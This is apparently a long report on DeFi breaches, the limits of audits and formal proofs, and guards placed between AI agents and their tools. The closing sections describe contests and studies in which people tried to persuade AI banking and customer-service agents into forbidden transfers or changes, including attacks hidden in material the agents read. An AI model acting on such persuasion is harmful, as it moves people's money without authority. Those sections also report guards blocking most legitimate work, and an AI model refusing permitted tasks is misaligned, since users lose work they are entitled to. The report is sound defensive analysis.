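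LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to 6 March 2026, when attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into installing malicious software. They used the developer's account to reach the servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data. They altered two of these servers to send the verifier false data while still sending accurate data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. On 18 April they knocked out the external servers the verifier also relied on. The verifier then signed a message about a deposit that had never taken place, and KelpDAO's contract released tokens worth $292 million.

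The contract worked as written. Its settings required one valid signature from one named verifier, and it received one and checked it correctly. The verifier's keys remained secure. In a table of five safeguards, LayerZero lists two that failed. One was the number of verifiers, which it says was KelpDAO's responsibility. The other was the protection of the verifier's data, which was LayerZero's own responsibility.

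The companies' first accounts were less balanced. On 19 April, KelpDAO's *Incident Response* (2026) placed the failure "outside of Kelp's operational domain". The same day, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) described the theft as a "direct consequence" of KelpDAO's decision to use a single verifier against LayerZero's advice.

A day later, KelpDAO replied that the single verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had confirmed the choice as appropriate, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). In a longer rebuttal, KelpDAO claimed that the two companies had discussed the setup in eight meetings over about two and a half years, and that LayerZero had never flagged it as a serious risk. LayerZero answered that KelpDAO had started with more than one verifier and then "manually downgraded" to one, as the news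 site Unchained reports. LayerZero later wrote in its incident report that KelpDAO had gone from two verifiers to one.

These accounts are partly compatible. KelpDAO could have started with two verifiers and later switched to a setup that appeared in LayerZero's documentation and that LayerZero's staff had approved. Banteg, an independent researcher, couldn't prove which settings KelpDAO had used first, but observed that LayerZero's default was the same setup LayerZero had criticised. LayerZero disputes this, saying that its defaults almost always require several verifiers and that its single-verifier templates point to a dummy verifier, which is meant to make developers choose their own.

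KelpDAO's one-verifier setup was common. In *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, yyctrader reports that KelpDAO cited public data on 2,665 active contracts. About 47% of them required one verifier, 45% required two and about 5% required three or more. These figures are hard to reconcile with LayerZero's statement that the setup "directly contradicts" its consistent recommendation, unless the teams behind about 1,250 contracts ignored that advice.

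The setup seems to have been much less common where large sums were at stake. Unchained reports an estimate that $4.5 billion was at risk behind single verifiers. LayerZero says the theft affected 0.36% of the value of the assets on its system. If that refers to the $292 million, the total is about $81 billion, and single verifiers protected less than 6% of it. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may measure value differently, but it suggests that KelpDAO was unusual among projects of its size.

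LayerZero (2026) eventually conceded part of the argument. On 8 May, it said it had been a mistake to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, and added, "We didn't police what our DVN [verifier] was securing". The verifier now checks each project's settings and does not sign unless they require another verifier. LayerZero's account does not suggest that this check was impossible before the theft.

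At least four groups could have noticed the problem, which was "just a setting" according to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). KelpDAO controlled the setting but treated message verification as LayerZero's responsibility. LayerZero could read it, but its policy was to sign for whatever arrangement a customer chose. Bug bounty researchers had little reason to examine it because, according to KelpDAO, LayerZero's programme excluded projects' choices of verifier. The fourth group was KelpDAO's auditors, but OpenZeppelin points out that auditors don't normally examine how a client has configured another company's service.

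### False prices and false messages

KelpDAO's contract applied a sensible rule to a false message. A contract can also apply a sensible rule to a false price. Suppose a lender allows loans of up to 80% of the value of the collateral. A borrower deposits a million tokens, each worth $1, so the limit should be $800,000. If the oracle reports a price of $10, the lender's code will multiply correctly and enforce a limit of $8 million. The borrower can then take the $8 million and never repay it, leaving the lender with tokens worth $1 million.

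An oracle can report a harmful price because of a fault or a bad setting, but it can also do so while working correctly. If somebody has pushed up a token's market price, which is easier when few people trade the token, the oracle accurately reports the inflated price. Testing the oracle would not reveal the problem, because the weakness is in the market.

Hacken counts five breaches through oracle manipulation or misconfiguration in the first quarter of 2026, with losses of $20.7 million, and three in the second, with losses of $1.4 million. These eight were 11% of the 72 breaches through contract faults in that half-year and caused 13% of the losses from such faults. The share is higher in Beyer's longer record, at 20% of breaches of all kinds.

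These counts depend heavily on how record keepers classify attacks with several causes. The thieves at Drift also inflated an oracle price, but Hacken files that breach under access control. Counting it as a false input would raise that category's half-year losses from about $22 million to $307 million. Hacken also counts the attack on the lender Venus among the five first-quarter cases but describes it as a "donation attack", for which it has a separate category.

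The oracle's operator is responsible for reporting prices correctly, while the people who run the protocol decide which tokens to accept and how much to rely on any one price source. Auditors can check how the contract uses the price, and they often consider whether someone could profit by manipulating it. But their answer depends partly on how actively people trade the token, which can change the week after the audit.

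The weakness exploited at Venus in 2026 had been documented in lenders of the same design since 2022. Five firms had audited the protocol, and attackers had used the same type of fault against another Venus deployment 13 months earlier. The 2026 attacker spent nine months building up a position in one token before using it. Venus had the information and the authority to act, so a gap between remits does not explain this case well.

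Hacken estimates that comparing several price sources, averaging prices over time and rejecting large deviations would have stopped three of the five first-quarter attacks, but not the other two. Hacken sells security services and made this estimate in hindsight.

Using several sources adds protection only if they can't all be wrong for the same reason. In its first statement on KelpDAO, LayerZero described the two altered servers as independent, running on separate clusters with no direct connection. The later report shows that one developer's stolen credentials gave the attackers a way into both. An audit of KelpDAO's contract could not have revealed this, because the contract received only the verifier's signature.

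### Bybit: a false approval screen

In February 2025, staff at Bybit, a centralised exchange, approved a transaction that gave thieves about $1.4 billion. No one had stolen their keys. They reviewed and signed transactions on a web page provided by another company, Safe. According to OpenZeppelin, the attackers spent more than two weeks getting into Safe's systems and then altered the program behind the page. The page showed the signers a different transaction from the one they were signing.

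The contract detected nothing unusual because it could check whether the right people had signed, but not what they had seen on their screens. More signers wouldn't have helped if they had relied on the same page. A multisig protects against one dishonest or careless signer only if the others notice, and a false screen can deceive all of them at once.

Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study for Japan's financial regulator, identifies a wider pattern of this kind. Attackers tamper with a screen or the program that prepares a transaction, rather than with the keys, so that the legitimate signing process carries out the theft.

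Safe was responsible for the page, but Bybit's signers could have used a separate tool to work out what they were about to sign. The audit had covered only the contract. Bybit couldn't watch every change Safe made to its software, but Deloitte Tohmatsu says a customer that relies on an outside service for signing should still evaluate how the supplier controls access and program changes, and should add its own protection in case the supplier fails.

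LayerZero has since built a signing tool that provides such protection. Each signer's own device works out exactly what the signer is approving, so LayerZero's servers can't substitute another transaction. Each signer also runs a private program that checks for anomalies using criteria their colleagues don't know. LayerZero developed the tool after one of its signers used the company's signing device for a personal trade, apparently by mistake, a lapse that reviewing a contract's code would not have revealed.

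The customer-facing website can fail in the same way. In March 2026, the web address of Compound, a well-established lender with several audits, sent visitors to an imitation site on a domain registered the day before. Hacken found no confirmed losses from this or three similar incidents that quarter, because the teams responded quickly.

### Drift: approvals gathered in advance

Drift's administrators approved changes through a multisig. Drift runs on Solana, a blockchain that allows people to sign a transaction that somebody else can submit later. Over about six months, attackers gained the trust of members of Drift's security council and got them to sign such transactions. According to OpenZeppelin, the members didn't realise they were handing over administrative control.

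On 1 April 2026 the attackers had the approvals they needed. They created a worthless token, inflated its price in the oracle and took about $285 million from Drift's vaults in roughly twelve minutes. The attackers had prepared for months, but the multisig had no timelock, so the team had almost no time to react to the theft.

Each signer could have refused, and the council could have required a delay. The signers were probably poor judges of the danger by then, because the attackers had spent months making the requests seem normal. The missing timelock was easier to find because it was a setting, and anyone reviewing the multisig could have asked how soon after a signature an irreversible payment could go through. But a code audit usually checks whether only administrators can use administrative powers, and leaves the client to decide who the administrators are and how quickly they may act.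 According to OpenZeppelin, a single contract audit doesn't examine as a whole how many people can approve or veto a critical operation.

Some multisigs offer little protection by design. In the second quarter of 2026, StablR, which issues digital currencies, lost $2.8 million after attackers compromised a key that could create new tokens. Hacken describes a one-of-three arrangement, in which any one of three key holders could act alone, so each additional holder gave attackers another person to target. Users therefore learn very little about an account's safety from knowing that it is a multisig.

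### Resolv: 18 audits and one stolen key

Resolv Labs issued USR, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Creating new tokens required a key that Resolv kept in a cloud service. In March 2026 attackers broke into the service, took the key and created 80 million tokens with no assets backing them. The recorded loss was $25 million.

Hacken lists Resolv both under key compromises and among six audited protocols that lost money through contract faults, but its figures fit only the first label. Resolv's full loss appears under access control, and it can't be in the contract total. Only one category of contract fault exceeds $25 million, and it consists of a single breach, at Truebit. The other categories are too small to include Resolv's loss. If Hacken included Resolv among the six by mistake, then 5 of the quarter's 28 contract breaches (18%) hit protocols known to have audits, rather than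 6 (21%).

Checking how well Resolv protected its key was a job for whoever managed the cloud account, or for a specialist Resolv could have hired, not for the auditors.

But the code did determine how much damage a stolen key could do. Hacken argues that a cap on the number of tokens created per transaction or per hour would have limited the loss to a fraction of the total. Anyone reading the contract could have seen the need for a cap by asking what would happen if the key were stolen, without having to predict a break-in at the cloud service. Some of the 18 reports may have raised this question, and Resolv may have accepted the risk. If none did, the auditors missed a problem they could have found.

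### Did the audits fail?

OpenZeppelin argues that auditors were not at fault in the KelpDAO breach, because they examine the logic of the code and KelpDAO's contracts had no bug to find. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells both audits and the broader reviews it recommends alongside them, but it accurately describes what clients hire auditors to do.

LayerZero's version of events would strengthen the argument. If KelpDAO did reduce its verifiers from two to one, an audit report that had correctly recorded two would have become outdated through no fault of the auditor.

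Users can reasonably reply that they deposited money in a service, not in source files, and that they lose the same amount whether the fault is in the code, a setting or somebody's laptop. OpenZeppelin itself concedes that the industry has often treated "audited" as if it meant "secure".

Nomad advertised itself as "security-first", and a post on its social media account quoted its chief executive as saying "We're secure... period". According to the FTC, the same executive internally described the product as a free interface to a protocol that might have bugs, and another executive agreed that there were "no guarantees of safety". The FTC argues that the public statements mattered to users because users stood to lose substantial assets if the bridge was insecure. It brought its complaint against the company, not the auditors. A proposed order would prohibit Nomad from misrepresenting its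 security, according to an FTC press release.

Professional users also relied on the whole system. The lender Aave accepted KelpDAO's token as collateral, and the thieves borrowed against tokens that were no longer backed by anything. Hacken puts the resulting bad debt at roughly $177 million, although Aave's own contracts also worked as written. Lido's *Kelp Incident Review* reports that one of its investment products had an exposure of up to about 9,000 ether, or $21 million, in a severe scenario.

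Such firms have less excuse than ordinary depositors. Deloitte Tohmatsu expects a business that relies on an outside assessment to check the assessment's scope, date and exclusions, and whether the reported problems have been fixed. Few individuals could do this for every protocol they use. Even someone who read all of KelpDAO's audit reports might have learned nothing about the verifier, because auditors did not have to cover that setting.

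The claim that the audit did not fail also holds better for some breaches than for others:

| Breach | What an auditor could have seen in the code | How well the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bybit | Nothing; the contract received valid signatures | Fully |
| KelpDAO | That the contract would accept a single verifier if set to do so | Well |
| Raydium | That the old contracts still accepted deposits, if anyone had asked for a review when Raydium retired them | Well |
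| Nomad | The faulty check, but only in a review of the repair together with the existing settings | Well, unless auditors approved the repair |
| Drift | That an approved change could take effect without delay, if the multisig was in scope | Partly |
| Resolv | How many tokens one key could create | Partly, unless a report raised it |
| Thetanuts | Probably the faulty calculation itself | Poorly |

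Most of the auditors seem to have done what their clients asked, but the clients often asked for too narrow a review. Runtime Verification says protocols buy a code audit from one firm, a review of their key handling from another and monitoring from a third. Each service may be good, but nobody starts from a list of everything the system depends on, so they cannot reliably tell what is missing. Runtime Verification sells the kind of formal modelling it proposes as a remedy, but its diagnosis fits KelpDAO well, where every party could point to a part that had worked.

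Auditors can fairly ask to be judged only on breaches through code they reviewed (0.6% to 2.7% of audited protocols), but depositors should use the rate for all breaches (around 5%).

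## What mathematical proof adds, and where it stops

An auditor reads code and tries the cases that look dangerous. A formal proof covers every case, so it could catch the kind of fault that auditors missed at Euler, Cetus and Balancer, but only if the fault breaks a property that the proof covers. Balancer's developers had machine-checked proofs for the pools that attackers emptied in 2025, but the attack broke none of the proved properties.

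### A daily limit written as a property

For the invoice guard, the property to prove is that the total paid today never exceeds $10,000. Let T be the guard's running total and a the amount of the next payment. The guard pays only if T + a ≤ 10,000, and then replaces T with T + a.

The proof starts at the beginning of the day, when T is 0 and therefore within the limit. If T is within the limit before a request, it remains so afterwards, because the guard either rejects the request and leaves T unchanged or approves it only after checking that the new total is at most 10,000. So T stays within the limit after any number of requests, whatever their amounts and order.

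Software can do this kind of reasoning on real code. *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, by Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, demonstrates a tool from the firm Certora on a few lines that transfer money between accounts. The tool checks whether a transfer can ever change the sum of all balances. It finds a case that a human tester might never try, in which Alice has 20 and sends 18 to herself. The code calculates both new balances before storing either, 2 for the sender and 38 for the recipient. It stores the 2 and then overwrites it with the 38, so Alice gains 18.

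Sometimes the tool runs out of time, especially when the code multiplies and divides a lot. When Sagiv and colleagues checked an exchange, one of their rules timed out. They got a proof in 36 minutes after replacing the hardest functions with simpler descriptions. This is safe only if the real functions fit the descriptions for every input, which needs a separate check.

The proof for the invoice guard is about T, a number in the guard's memory. Whether T matches what the company means by "paid today" depends on how the guard counts refunds, bank fees and payments scheduled for tomorrow. If it subtracts refunds from T and a supplier refunds $3,000, then $13,000 can leave the account in one day without T ever exceeding $10,000.

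The guard also needs a clock to determine when "today" starts and ends. If T returns to 0 at midnight, the guard can release $10,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $10,000 two minutes later. If the agent can change the clock, the limit provides very little protection.

If the limit is a setting, L, the property becomes T ≤ L. This stays true even if somebody with the administrator's password raises L to $1 million. But it becomes false if the administrator lowers L to $5,000 when T is already $9,700, so the attempted proof would fail. The company then has to decide whether a lower limit should apply at once or from the next day.

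Formal verification forces such decisions, which is useful even before anyone completes a proof. Runtime Verification makes a similar case for DeFi protocols. But the finished property doesn't require the guard to allow anything, so a guard that refused every payment would satisfy it.

### What Certora proved at Balancer and Euler

Certora proved two main properties of Balancer's pools in 2022. The shares that users hold never add up to more than the recorded total, and nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool.

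In a simplified example, a thief uses mispriced trades to extract 500 tokens from a pool with 1,000 shares and 1,000 tokens. Users still hold all 1,000 recorded shares, and nobody has created new ones. Both properties hold, but each share now has only half a token behind it. Certora therefore overstates what the proofs established when it says they ensured that user balances "always reflected actual underlying assets", although it concedes that they were too weak to catch the rounding error.

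Certora names two other properties that would have caught it. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than they started with, and no operation should lower the value of a share. The theft in the example immediately violates the second property. Certora knew about the swap property before the attack, since Sagiv and colleagues list it among the standard properties of an exchange.

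Stating the right property might not have been enough. To make the 2022 proofs manageable, Certora had replaced Balancer's pricing formulas with simpler ones, which can hide small rounding errors that build up. The full calculation in Balancer's next version was still too complex for the tool, so Certora proved the swap property on a simplified pool and relied on additional tests for the rest. Trail of Bits also warns that the usual rule of rounding in the protocol's favour no longer catches every dangerous case.

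Euler's breach better supports the case for proof. The missing solvency check violated a property that a lender's developers would naturally want to prove. Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* describes such a proof for the second version, which the company built after the theft, but doesn't mention any for the first. Sagiv and colleagues quote an interview that describes the proved property as accounts staying "healthy under all conditions" and claims that this would have prevented the 2023 breach.

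The claim is plausible, but whether it holds depends on exactly which property is proved. In Euler Finance's version, an account may become more or less healthy only through a change in what it holds or owes, or in asset prices. Read literally, this would have allowed the 2023 attack, because the donation changed the donor's balance. The interview's wording can't be exact either, since no contract can keep a loan healthy when the price of its collateral collapses. The formal version has to specify these exceptions, and a depositor who has read only the English summary can't tell which faults the proof rules out.

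Nobody has reported a theft that broke the property Certora proved for Euler's second version. This is weak evidence that the proof alone prevented theft, because that version also went through dozens of audits. Euler's backers also put about $3.5 million in live contracts and invited people to take it, but nobody had taken it after 13 days.

The loss records list whether victims had audits but not whether they had proofs, so nobody can calculate a breach rate for proved contracts as the earlier sections did for audited ones. Proofs do find faults in practice. Certora (2026) reported in March that its work on Suilend, a lender on the Sui blockchain, had exposed several subtle faults, none of which put money at immediate risk.

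### Vyper: correct source, faulty program

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler translates the code wrongly. *Curve Finance and the Vyper Vulnerability* (Anderson, 2023) reports that attackers took about $70 million from several pools at the exchange Curve on 30 July 2023. Developers had written the pools in Vyper, a programming language for smart contracts, and had protected them against reentrancy, but the compiler broke that protection.

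Vyper lets programmers put a named lock on several functions, so that none can start while another is running. The invoice guard might need one if it had separate functions for single payments and batches. Suppose T is $7,200 and each function is about to pay $2,500. If the second starts before the first has updated T, both calculate a new total of $9,700 and both pay, bringing the actual total to $12,200. A shared lock would make the second function wait or fail.

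In three versions of Vyper, the compiler gave each function its own lock, even when the programmer had used the same lock name for several functions. The locks therefore stopped a function from interrupting itself but not from interrupting the others.

Vyperlang, the team that maintains Vyper, traces the fault to a July 2021 fix. An earlier version had sometimes stored a lock in the same place as a contract's ordinary data. While fixing this, the developers removed the code that made functions with the same lock name share one lock. Their tests didn't check whether one function could interrupt another, though preventing that is the only reason to give two functions the same lock.

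The developers corrected the compiler four months later without realising how dangerous the fault had been. A note on the first part of the correction described it as an optimisation problem. They added the missing test, but nobody warned the teams that had already deployed contracts compiled with the faulty versions. Attackers exploited the fault 20 months after the correction. OSV (2023), a public database of software flaws, dates the fault's official publication to 7 August 2023, eight days after the thefts.

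The "Verified" label on a blockchain website would not have exposed the fault, because recompiling the source with the same faulty compiler produces code that matches the deployed contract. A proof about the source would also have remained valid, even though the compiler introduced an error into the deployed code.

A proof about the compiled program could have exposed the Vyper fault, if someone had specified what the locks should do. Certora's tool works on compiled code, and Sagiv and colleagues cite a release note in which Solidity's developers thank a Certora researcher for reporting a compiler bug. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* reports that responders recognised the Vyper fault by reading compiled code, where two functions with the same lock name used different storage locations.

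### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

Evidence from outside DeFi shows more clearly where proved software fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates copies of data on several servers, which programmers often get wrong, and each came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and deliberately disrupting network and disk operations.

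| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server could treat one command as several |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed the same request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

The duplicate-request bug would matter to the invoice guard. IronFleet's code rejected duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. Similarly, a proof that the guard enforces the daily limit would not rule out duplicate payments, since paying a $2,500 invoice twice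 can leave the total well under $10,000.

The prover crash is more alarming because it could make any program appear correct, even one containing a plainly false statement. The program that ran the checks read a line reporting no errors and stopped before reaching the crash message. Incompatible files in IronFleet's own distribution could cause the crash.

Proof still helped these systems a great deal. Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 bugs in the corresponding protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unproved systems were much larger commercial-grade products. But luck is unlikely to explain why such a long search found no protocol bugs in the proved systems.

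They attribute this to redundancy. In ordinary software, one programmer's mistake is enough to cause a failure. In a proved component, a mistake in the code survives only if the specification or the verification tool happens to have a matching mistake. The connecting code lacks this protection. In one of the 11 bugs there, code generated from a proved program crashed because the proof did not cover memory use.

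A program based on a sound design can still have bugs if programmers write the code separately. Antithesis, a testing company, reported in 2026 on bugs in several implementations of Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. The implementations are ordinary programs, so these bugs are not failures of machine-verified code.

### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what, and companies now use it to authorise AI agents' actions. For the invoice guard, a Cedar rule could permit payments to approved suppliers. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the language's developers, mostly at Amazon, combined proof with testing.

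Cedar's developers first wrote a simple model of it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of the model. It refuses any request that no rule permits, and any request that some rule forbids, even if another rule permits it. The order of the rules makes no difference. The other properties include that its calculations always finish.

The program that customers run is written separately in another language, Rust, and is about nine times as long as the model. Nobody has proved that the two match. Instead, the developers feed millions of random requests and policies to both and check whether their answers differ. They considered proving properties of the Rust code directly, but judged that the available tools weren't ready.

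While working on the proofs, the developers found four bugs, all in the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before they are used. Testing found another 21. Ten of these were differences between the Rust program and the model, eight were in the parts that read and format policies, and three came from tests of whether policies that passed the validator could still cause certain errors. The part that reads policies has no model because the developers weren't sure what they could usefully prove about it.

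Proof covered a model of fewer than 1,700 lines, and many of the tests could find bugs only because the model supplied the right answers, so these numbers don't show that testing works five times as well as proof. But a company that relied on the seven proofs and skipped the tests would have deployed a program with many of those 21 bugs.

A customer can also write a bad policy in a correct language. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when it runs. Suppose one rule permits payments to approved suppliers and another forbids payments that would take the total above $10,000. If the customer misspells the field name for the total in the second rule, Cedar ignores that rule and permits over-limit payments to approved suppliers, even though all seven proved properties still hold. The validator would catch the misspelling if someone ran it.

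### Policies that a language model writes

Few office managers can write Cedar, so several systems now use a language model to translate ordinary English into rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made one widely available in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls against Cedar policies, which staff can write in English. AWS says automated reasoning then flags policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

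These checks can catch a rule that allows everything, but they are less likely to catch a limit of $100,000 where the manager meant $10,000, because both limits are reasonable and only the manager knows which one is right.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a full proof. A language model writes a policy as a short program, along with constraints that the program must satisfy. A verifier then either proves that the program satisfies them or reports what went wrong so that the model can try again. VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52% with no defence to zero.

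The proof probably contributed little to this result. A language model that judged the agent's actions, with no program or proof, also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40% of its tasks, compared with 63% under VeriGuard. In a test that added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the proof was added.

A model writes both the program and the constraints, so it can misunderstand the instruction in the same way twice. The verifier would confirm that the program meets the constraints, even though both reflect the same mistake. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user checking the constraints by hand. If no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible interpretation. The finished policies were right in 95% to 97% of cases on a test of rules for a web-browsing agent, and in every case on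 a test of access to hospital records.

When the policy is in use, a language model also extracts the facts to be checked, such as the amount, from the agent's output. If it reads $9,000 as $900, the proved program will correctly apply the rule to the wrong number.

Translation can also make rules too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a model to translate 88 rules for a medical records agent into Cedar. Ordinary software rejected rules with syntax errors or contradictions, and a second model judged whether the translation matched the original meaning. The researchers then replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many the policies would have blocked.

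On ordinary tasks with no attacker, they would have blocked the agent in 253 of the 259 runs where it tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues treat this high rate as a sign of thorough enforcement, but a policy that banned all changes would have scored 100%, and they didn't measure whether agents could still complete their tasks.

The policies also blocked many agents that changed nothing. In one set-up that Mondl and colleagues report, 94 of the 173 blocked runs included no attempt to change a record, which contradicts their statement that such runs can't be blocked.

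Some of the blocks may have been correct. Two of the rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before a change, and an agent in a recording can't go back and ask. But Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way. A company might not notice an overly generous policy until somebody exploited it, whereas it would notice an overly strict one within days.

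Cedar also keeps no memory of earlier requests, so another program, which Cedar's proofs don't cover, has to supply the invoice guard's running total.

AI may soon make proofs much less work to produce. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* reports that specialists already use models to draft definitions and fill in routine steps. The firm expects choosing the specification to remain difficult, and recommends that reviewers attack the specification and its assumptions as they would attack code. It sells this kind of review, but IronFleet's missing requirement and Balancer's missing property support the recommendation.

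### The faults that remain after a proof

Proof affects the six classes of fault in the DeFi record very unequally, and it adds a seventh.

| Class of fault | Effect of a proof |
|---|---|
| Errors inside reviewed code | Removes those that would violate a proved property |
| Later changes and old versions | Helps if developers repeat the proof after every change; old contracts keep their faults |
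| Settings | Helps only if the property covers every permitted setting |
| False inputs | Little or none, because the proof usually assumes that the inputs are true |
| Keys and signers | None, though a proved cap can limit what a stolen key can do |
| Compilers and other tools | Helps if the proof is about the compiled program, but the verification tool can fail as well |
| Errors in the specification | New; the program provably does something its owner didn't intend |

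If proofs eliminated every breach through reviewed code and changed nothing else, the earlier rough estimates imply that the share of audited protocols that suffer a breach would fall from about 5% to between 2.3% and 4.4%. Repeating the proofs after each change could lower it further, since some breaches came through later changes. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because Balancer's developers had proofs and still lost the money through reviewed code.

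The remaining faults would mostly be outside the proved program or in the description of what it should do. Ordinary tests can find many of these. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for the specifications, the verification tools and the few hundred lines of connecting code, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

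## How guards around AI agents have done so far

Researchers have begun to test guards placed between AI agents and their tools. In most of these experiments, a fixed check before each action stopped nearly everything that its rules forbade. The evidence from real deployments is less favourable, and includes patched flaws in well-known coding agents, sandboxes running outdated software, a wallet that paid out on a chatbot's instruction, and test environments that were mistakenly connected to the internet.

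### A payment agent with and without a check

The Open Agent Passport is a public specification for checking an agent's tool calls. Each agent has a "passport", a signed file that lists what the agent may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to $5,000 each. Before a tool runs, the program running the agent sends the request to a policy engine. The engine rejects the request if the passport is inactive or doesn't list that kind of action, or if no policy covers the action. It then checks details such as the amount and recipient against the limits and rejects the request at the first broken rule. If the program can't reach the engine, the tool doesn't run.

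*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that the guard software it describes typically takes 53 milliseconds to make a decision. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the software, tested it in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. At the easiest level, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) produced a transfer. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts did, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

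The guard was running at both levels, so the fall in attackers' success from 74.6% at the easiest level to zero at the hardest doesn't measure the effect of adding it. At the easiest level its policy allowed payments to anyone, and it approved 581 of the 586 requests it received. At the hardest level the passport listed no permitted actions and set a spending limit of zero. The contest therefore showed that people could persuade the agent and that a total ban held, but not whether the guard could allow some payments while stopping others.

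Uchibeke's follow-up, *APort Vault* (2026), tests this by replaying 4,371 of the contest's attacks against 14 recent models from eight companies, with and without the check. At three intermediate levels, the policy allowed payments only to one or three approved recipients. Money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of the 76,842 trials without the check and in none of the 69,297 trials with it. Of the trials with the check, 25,370 included a payment to an approved recipient. The engine refused 187 of the 25,640 requests it received at these levels, 148 of them because of the recipient.

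The models avoided most forbidden payments even without guards. They made a forbidden payment in only about 550 unguarded trials, and five of the 14 models never made one. The failures also came from few people. All 140 forbidden payments in the contest came from 24 of its 790 sessions, and 67 came from a single session.

The 69,297 trials without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem, because trials based on the same session are not independent. By a common rule of thumb, if none of n independent trials fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Uchibeke applies this to the 790 sessions and gets an upper limit of 3/790, or 0.38%.

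About 80% of the forbidden payments came from one group of attacks, which made it appear that someone had already checked the payee. These attacks had no effect on the guard, because it compares the actual recipient with the list and does not use the conversation.

However, the experiment could hardly have revealed a fault in the policy. It counted a failure only when money went to someone not on the list, which is the rule the guard enforced. A failure could therefore appear only if the code had a bug or a request bypassed the guard. All 25,370 payments followed messages from attackers, and nobody judged whether the recipients were owed the money. By this measure, the invoice guard would succeed even if it paid a forged bill in the name of an approved supplier.

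The specification assumes that the surrounding program calls the engine before every tool call, that the engine works correctly and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. The version described in March also checked each call separately, so a series of small payments could together exceed a limit that each payment stayed under. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

### How much useful work remains

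Guards can sometimes make agents more successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline's customer-service agent whose booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy prohibited it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final booking records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

The researchers added four "gates", short programs that compare a proposed change with the booking database. They check whether a customer may cancel, whether baggage charges are right, whether the number of passengers stays the same and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts. A repeat with 750 attempts gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed correctly all five times rose from 8%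 to 26%. Blocking a wrongful cancellation, which would have ruined the task, left the booking intact and gave the agent a reason to try something else.

The four gates varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, of which 40 were legitimate. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. Their figures only partly support this, because removing that gate from a five-gate version lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points. Removing any one of the other four raised it by 3 to 6 points, so the agent might have done better with fewer rules.

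Gates also add little where the tools already enforce the policy. In a simulated shop whose tools refused forbidden changes, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a drop that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug in a gate, which blocked corrected requests that the shop's tools would have accepted.

If one of these gates crashes, the agent's request goes through, whereas the Open Agent Passport refuses the request when it can't reach a decision. Letting requests through keeps a booking service running, but it would be a poor choice for a limit on payments.

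*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard whose decision procedure has a machine-checked proof. Without the guard, five models working on customer-service tasks made at least 33 changes that violated the formal policy. With it, they made none. Overall success was 70.9% with the guard and 72.7% without it, not a significant difference. Unlike the airline gates, this guard didn't raise success, probably because there were so few violations to prevent.

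A model acting as judge still found that agents had broken the written policy in 6.5% of guarded runs, down from 9.7%. The formal policy included only the rules that a program could check at a tool call, so some of these cases may be real violations of the other rules. Others may be the judge's mistakes.

In a separate test with deliberate attacks, the guard prevented much more of the agents' useful work. It cut the success rate of direct attacks by about 90%, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks hidden in material the agents read from 22.3% to 3.8%. But it also cut the success rate on ordinary tasks by 76%, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents permission only to read. There was no such drop on telecom tasks, which required no changes to records.

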